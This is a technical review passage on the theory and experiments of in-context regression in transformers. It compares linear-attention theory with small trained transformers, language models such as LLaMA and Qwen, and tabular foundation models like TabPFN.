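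In this theory, longer test prompts always reduce the layer's error. More pretraining sequences also remove noise, but they can move the layer from underconfidence to overconfidence or back, so accuracy and calibration may not improve together. Rysmakhanov and colleagues found that longer prompts also brought a small softmax model's outputs closer to the true values, but the effect of more pretraining sequences was less clear.

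Training without a penalty also needs enough sequences to keep the weights finite. If T/d² is below a critical ratio, some matrix classifies every pretraining query correctly, and the weights grow without limit. The critical ratio is 2 when the labels are pure chance and higher when they are informative, so d = 64 requires at least 8,192 sequences. Frei and Vardi's theorem applies below this ratio, where the weights diverge but their direction converges, and the direction is enough to determine the predicted class.

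### Corruption that does not average out

Most of the noise so far is independent of the inputs, or at least favours no wrong answer, so more demonstrations reduce its effect. Corruption that depends on the input in a consistent way is different. Suppose that each label is w·x_i + b(x_i) + z_i. As the prompt grows, least squares with centred inputs approaches

w + Λ⁻¹·E[x·b(x)],

where Λ is the input covariance. A constant error b adds nothing to this limit, although it still shifts labels. If b(x) = v·x, the estimate approaches w + v, and no other method can do better from the prompt alone, because the labels are exactly those of a different linear function. Only knowledge from pretraining that w + v is an unlikely task could help.

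An adversary may instead change a few labels by a lot. If the prediction is Σ a_i·y_i, changing label i by δ changes the prediction by a_i·δ. With the weights from the first such example, 0.6 and 1.2, raising the second label by 10 raises the prediction by 12.

More data do not remove the error caused by an adversary who controls a fixed share of the labels. Suppose we estimate a constant from labels with noise of variance 1, and an adversary raises 5 percent of the labels by 10. Random noise gives the average a typical error of 0.1 with 100 labels and 0.01 with 10,000, but the corruption shifts it by 0.5 in both cases. The median shifts by only about 0.07, but this shift also persists with more labels. Ridge regression and the linear attention layer both take weighted sums of the labels, so an adversary can move their predictions arbitrarily far with a few extreme labels. Choosing a penalty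 on held-out demonstrations does not prevent this when those labels are corrupted too.

### Guarantees under changed test distributions

The adaptivity theorem of Ma, Wang and Samworth, described earlier for functions of unknown smoothness, also allows the test tasks to follow a different distribution from the pretraining tasks. If the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two distributions stays within a fixed limit, the pretrained transformer's error still falls at the best rate for each level of smoothness. This divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over pretraining tasks, where r is a task's probability at test time divided by its probability in pretraining.

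The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why a limit of this kind is useful. If e(f) is the expected squared error on task f, then

average of e over test tasks ≤ √(1 + χ²)·√(average of e² over pretraining tasks).

If the second factor falls at the best rate as N grows, the test error does too, and the change in tasks affects only the constant.

The factor √(1 + χ²) can be large in high dimensions. If pretraining coefficients are Gaussian with variance 1 and test coefficients have variance 1.5, then 1 + χ² is 1.15 for one coefficient but about 18 for 20 independent coefficients, which makes the factor about 4.2. If the test variance is 2 or more, χ² is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound.

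The same inequality applies to whole prompts, but it gives no useful bound when a model pretrained on exact labels is tested on noisy ones. With more than d demonstrations, noisy labels almost never fit any linear function exactly, so such prompts have probability zero in pretraining and χ² is infinite. The network of Garg and colleagues still predicted about as accurately as least squares on these prompts.

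## Do trained transformers and language models behave as the theory says?

Almost every network described so far learned from regression prompts and nothing else. A language model such as GPT-3 differs from those networks in at least four ways:

- It reads numbers as text. In the theory, each number is an entry in a vector. A language model receives "3.14" as a few tokens (fragments of text) and has to work out the value. According to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), all the models tested had trouble comparing two numbers in different notations when the numbers were within about 7 percent of each other, even after five worked examples.
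- Its examples are rarely independent draws. A user picks them, often because they resemble each other.
- It learned by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Little of that text lists inputs and outputs of one unknown function.
- It has many layers of softmax attention, while most proofs about training concern a single simplified layer.

Any of these differences could break a step in a proof, so only experiments can show how far the results carry over.

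### Linear functions outside the training range

Small transformers trained on regression prompts stop behaving like least squares when the numbers get large. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 models, with up to 18 layers, on one-variable functions f(x) = ax + b. In the main experiment, a, b and x were drawn from a standard Gaussian and the labels had no noise. They trained each model on about 1.3 billion examples.

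At test time they kept the inputs the same but drew a and b with a larger standard deviation, s. The table gives mean squared errors, leaving out the first two predictions in each prompt. Two exact examples determine a line, so least squares would have zero error throughout.

| Predictor | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
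| 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of the three nearest labels | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always zero | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

The 12-layer model is nearly perfect on familiar functions, but at s = 10 its error is 18 times that of averaging three labels.

Naim and colleagues traced the failure to what they call boundary values, limits that a model's predictions do not cross. When a, b and x are uniform between −5 and 5, the largest possible value of ax + b is 5·5 + 5 = 30. A model trained on this distribution and given f(x) = 9x followed the line up to about 30 and then predicted a constant. Much further out, its predictions became erratic. Training on a wider range moved the limits outwards but made the model less accurate on small values.

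One suggestion is that models memorise the largest and smallest values seen in training. This fits the results for models trained on uniform data, but the predictions of the 12-layer model trained on Gaussian data levelled off at about 13.7, although the largest of its 1.3 billion training outputs should have been around 20. Predictions seem to level off where training examples become very rare, rather than at the most extreme example.

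Naim and colleagues distinguish two senses of learning a linear function. In the first, the average error is close to zero on functions from the training distribution. In the second, the model works out the function's coefficients, a and b, and can then predict at any x. They conclude that their models learned only in the first sense and do not use linear regression. They conjecture that the models instead interpolate between input-output patterns stored during training, but say they have not shown this.

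Defenders of the theory can reply that its theorems guarantee only the first sense, a low average error on the pretraining distribution. In the Gaussian experiment, only about 4 in 10 million training outputs exceeded 13.7 in absolute value, so the pretraining loss hardly depends on how the network handles such values. At s = 10, more than a quarter of the outputs are that large.

The reply defends the theorems, but it does not justify describing a trained transformer as a least squares solver. The failure also depends on the architecture. The single linear attention layer that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed has no such limit, because its prediction is proportional to the labels. With a deeper network, a user can avoid part of the problem by dividing the labels by their standard deviation and then multiplying the prediction by the same number.

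### Do language models perform gradient descent?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested whether LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model pretrained on text, performs gradient descent on its prompt. The constructions described earlier do not show whether such models do this.

The experiments used four text classification datasets, covering news topics, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition, the model received up to eight demonstrations in its prompt. In the other, gradient descent fine-tuned the model's weights on the same demonstrations for 200 passes, and the model then received only the query. Further tests updated only a single attention matrix, in one middle or one deep layer, because the constructions place the regression in a small part of the network.

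They also compared the model's ten most probable next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that had the same demonstrations in a different order. Prompting was also more accurate in most settings. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 0.36 and 0.49. Reaching 0.65 to 0.75, which they describe as comparable to prompting with a few examples, took 512.

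Their second argument was based on the order of the demonstrations. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's output changed when they reordered the demonstrations. It changed more than the output of a model fine-tuned on one example at a time.

These results are strong evidence that prompting is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the constructions, which run gradient descent on a small regression problem held in the network's intermediate values. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi could test only two guesses about where such a problem might be. The overlap measure is also hard to interpret, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes usually shared few top tokens.

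In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, but far fewer of LLaMA's weights are close to zero. This difference does not by itself show that LLaMA computes something else, because rotating the coordinates of the internal vectors would fill in those zeros without changing what a linear attention layer computes.

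Later work has not settled the question, which *From Words to Numbers* (2024) still describes as a matter of debate. There is also evidence against the Bayesian account of language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), cited in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), found that language models violate the martingale condition. Under this condition, a model's prediction should stay the same on average if it first extends the prompt with examples sampled from its own predictions.

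### Regression from numbers written as text

Akata and colleagues gave language models noisy regression problems as text and compared their predictions with statistical benchmarks. They drew functions of one to four inputs from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions whose values at nearby inputs are correlated. The process's kernel sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance, and so how smooth the functions are. When the kernel and noise variance are known, the posterior mean has an exact formula similar to that of ridge regression.

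The prompts contained up to 49 demonstrations. The main models were three versions of Qwen-3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were Gaussian process regression and copying the label of the nearest input. The models' errors fell as demonstrations were added, generally came close to those of Gaussian process regression, and stayed well below those of copying. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

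The language models had a lower error than Gaussian process regression on quickly varying functions with few demonstrations. No method can have a lower average error than the exact posterior mean, so the Gaussian process regression may have had to estimate its settings from very little data.

The noise makes this a weaker test than it seems. Akata and colleagues give a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise, so half the variance of each label is noise. Even predicting with the true function would give a mean absolute error of 0.025, while always predicting zero, without using the demonstrations, would give 0.036. Copying the nearest label can do no better than predicting zero, because the copied label contains its own noise. The narrow range of possible errors may also explain why Akata and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between functions of one and four inputs, where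 the theory predicts a large one. They used only one noise level, so the experiment does not show how error grows with noise.

Of the kernels compared, the roughest best explained the models' predictions for functions of one input, but the comparison favors this kernel because it spreads its probability over a wider range of values. Even predictions from Gaussian processes with a smooth kernel looked more likely under the rough one. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions gave clearer results, bringing its errors on new smooth functions closer to the Gaussian process benchmark.

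Variable names in real data give a language model information that the numbers alone do not. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compared five language models with three supervised methods that learn only from the numbers, using 20 scientific datasets with named variables. It measured R², the share of the variance that a method explains, which is negative if the method does worse than predicting the mean.

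| Examples | Language models, median R² | Supervised methods, median R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.346 | −0.081 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.846 |

With five examples, the language models had the higher R² on 19 of the 20 datasets, including all six published after the models' training data ended. With 100 examples, they had the higher R² on only ten. A Bayesian predictor with a useful prior would behave the same way.

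### Tabular foundation models

The practical models most similar to the networks in the theory are tabular foundation models, which make predictions for new rows of a table. Rows with known labels serve as demonstrations, and a row without a label is the query. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of TabPFN that handles regression and was pretrained on about 100 million synthetic datasets.

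1. Draw a random graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects.
2. Give random values to the variables that have no causes, and compute all the others from their causes with random functions, such as small neural networks or decision trees. Add Gaussian noise at every arrow.
3. Choose one variable as the label and others as the inputs, and hide some of the labels.
4. Train the transformer to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset.

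TabPFN outputs a probability distribution for each label, and training raises the log probability of the true value. As with squared error, this makes Bayesian prediction the target of pretraining, and the synthetic datasets define the prior. As in the theory, every sequence has a new task, but the functions come from a much richer class. The noise in a label is also richer and can be skewed or depend on the inputs, because Gaussian noise added early in the graph passes through later functions.

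TabPFN also avoids some of the gaps between theory and language models. It receives numbers as numbers, standardises them, and ignores the order of the rows.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 28 real regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled the root mean squared errors on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. TabPFN averaged 0.923 without tuning. CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, averaged 0.872 without tuning and 0.875 with it. TabPFN also still performed well when they created outliers by multiplying a random 2 percent of the table's cells by random factors.

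### Comparisons with standard regression methods

Independent tests show more clearly where this approach helps. In *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) simulated linear functions of 100 inputs, only a few of which affected the label. They compared TabPFN with the Lasso and with SCAD, a variant of the Lasso that shrinks large coefficients less. The Lasso and SCAD could use 1,000 extra examples to choose their penalties.

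The table gives the mean squared error of each relevant coefficient, with 500 examples and a signal variance 1.22 times the noise variance. The last column is the theoretical error of least squares when the relevant inputs are known in advance.

| Relevant inputs | TabPFN | Lasso | SCAD | Least squares on the relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0085 | 0.0257 | 0.0078 | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
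| 30 | 0.117 | 0.088 | 0.072 | 0.052 |

When five inputs are relevant, TabPFN almost matches a method given the list of relevant inputs, but when 30 are relevant it does worse than the Lasso, even though the function is still linear. A network that simply carried out the Lasso would show neither pattern.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues also report that TabPFN's 95 percent prediction intervals contained the true label 95.2 percent of the time on five real datasets, compared with 93.8 percent for Gaussian process regression. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score only single-valued predictions, so there is less evidence about the quality of the predicted distributions.

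For low-noise problems, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, found a clear weakness. They compared a later version, TabPFN v2.5, with Gaussian processes on standard engineering test functions. One of these calculates the weight of an aircraft wing from ten inputs. With 400 examples, the errors relative to the standard deviation of the output were:

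| Noise | Gaussian process | TabPFN v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.057 |

The errors include the noise in the test labels. Squaring them and subtracting the noise variance gives TabPFN an excess risk roughly 1.4 times the Gaussian process's at the higher noise level, but about six times at the lower one. The linear attention layer showed the same pattern.

Neither method was more accurate overall. On another function of ten inputs, the Gaussian process had an error of 0.007 and TabPFN 0.100, while on a third function the errors were 0.337 and 0.105. The Gaussian process did badly on the third because its default kernel suited that function poorly, and a different kernel reduced its error a lot. Each method was more accurate on one of two real datasets. Johnson and colleagues report similar patterns under heavy-tailed Student t noise with four degrees of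 freedom.

Newer versions of TabPFN handle much larger tables. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, reports results with up to a million rows in *TabPFN-3* (2026). On four large regression datasets, where the models had to predict later data from earlier data, TabPFN-3 beat decision-tree methods that had eight hours of tuning. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) have since described a successor in *TabPFN-3.5*.

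Two changes in TabPFN-3 address problems that appear in the theory. Many constructions need different weights for different prompt lengths, and TabPFN-3 rescales its attention scores according to the number of rows. Its synthetic data also include tasks whose queries lie outside the range of the demonstrations, and Prior Labs shows an example of the model continuing a pattern beyond its data. If Naim and colleagues' models failed because pretraining never rewarded extrapolation, adding such tasks is the natural remedy.

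Outside the developers' benchmarks, the advantage is less consistent. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares classifiers on two collections of hospital records. XGBoost, another decision-tree method, scored 0.819 and 0.792, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reaches the conclusion in its title. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, found that TabPFN still separated the classes well when labels were corrupted, but they studied classification rather than regression.

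### Which predictions have experiments tested?

The table sets the theory's main predictions against the evidence from small transformers trained on regression prompts and from the larger models above.

| Prediction | Small transformers | Language models and tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions approach the posterior mean on familiar tasks | confirmed for several known priors | no direct test, since nobody can calculate the exact posterior |
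| Prior knowledge helps most when examples are few | confirmed | consistent with the results on variable names |
| Error from the network remains when the noise is very low | confirmed | consistent with Johnson and colleagues' results |
| More layers allow more steps of an algorithm | supported, though not at one step per layer | doubtful for TabPFN-3 |
| Error falls as N^(−2α/(2α+d)) for α-smooth functions | one small simulation | untested |
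| Large errors are more frequent under heavy-tailed noise than under sub-Gaussian noise of the same variance | untested | untested |

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* reports that altering 12 of TabPFN-3's 24 layers changed its scores on eight classification datasets by at most 0.003. The model therefore does not seem to depend on many small corrections made layer by layer, at least for classification.

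The rate would be fairly simple to test. For functions of two inputs, going from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations should reduce the worst-case excess risk about 10-fold if α = 1 and 22-fold if α = 2. TabPFN accepts tables of this size, and an experimenter can generate functions of known smoothness. But the rate describes the hardest functions in the class, and randomly generated functions may be much easier.

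Testing the role of sub-Gaussian noise would require a different measure of error. Johnson and colleagues report the median of 20 runs, which is almost unaffected by a failure that occurs in one prompt out of a hundred. An experiment would need to give each type of noise the same variance, test thousands of prompts per type, and compare the largest errors as well as the average.
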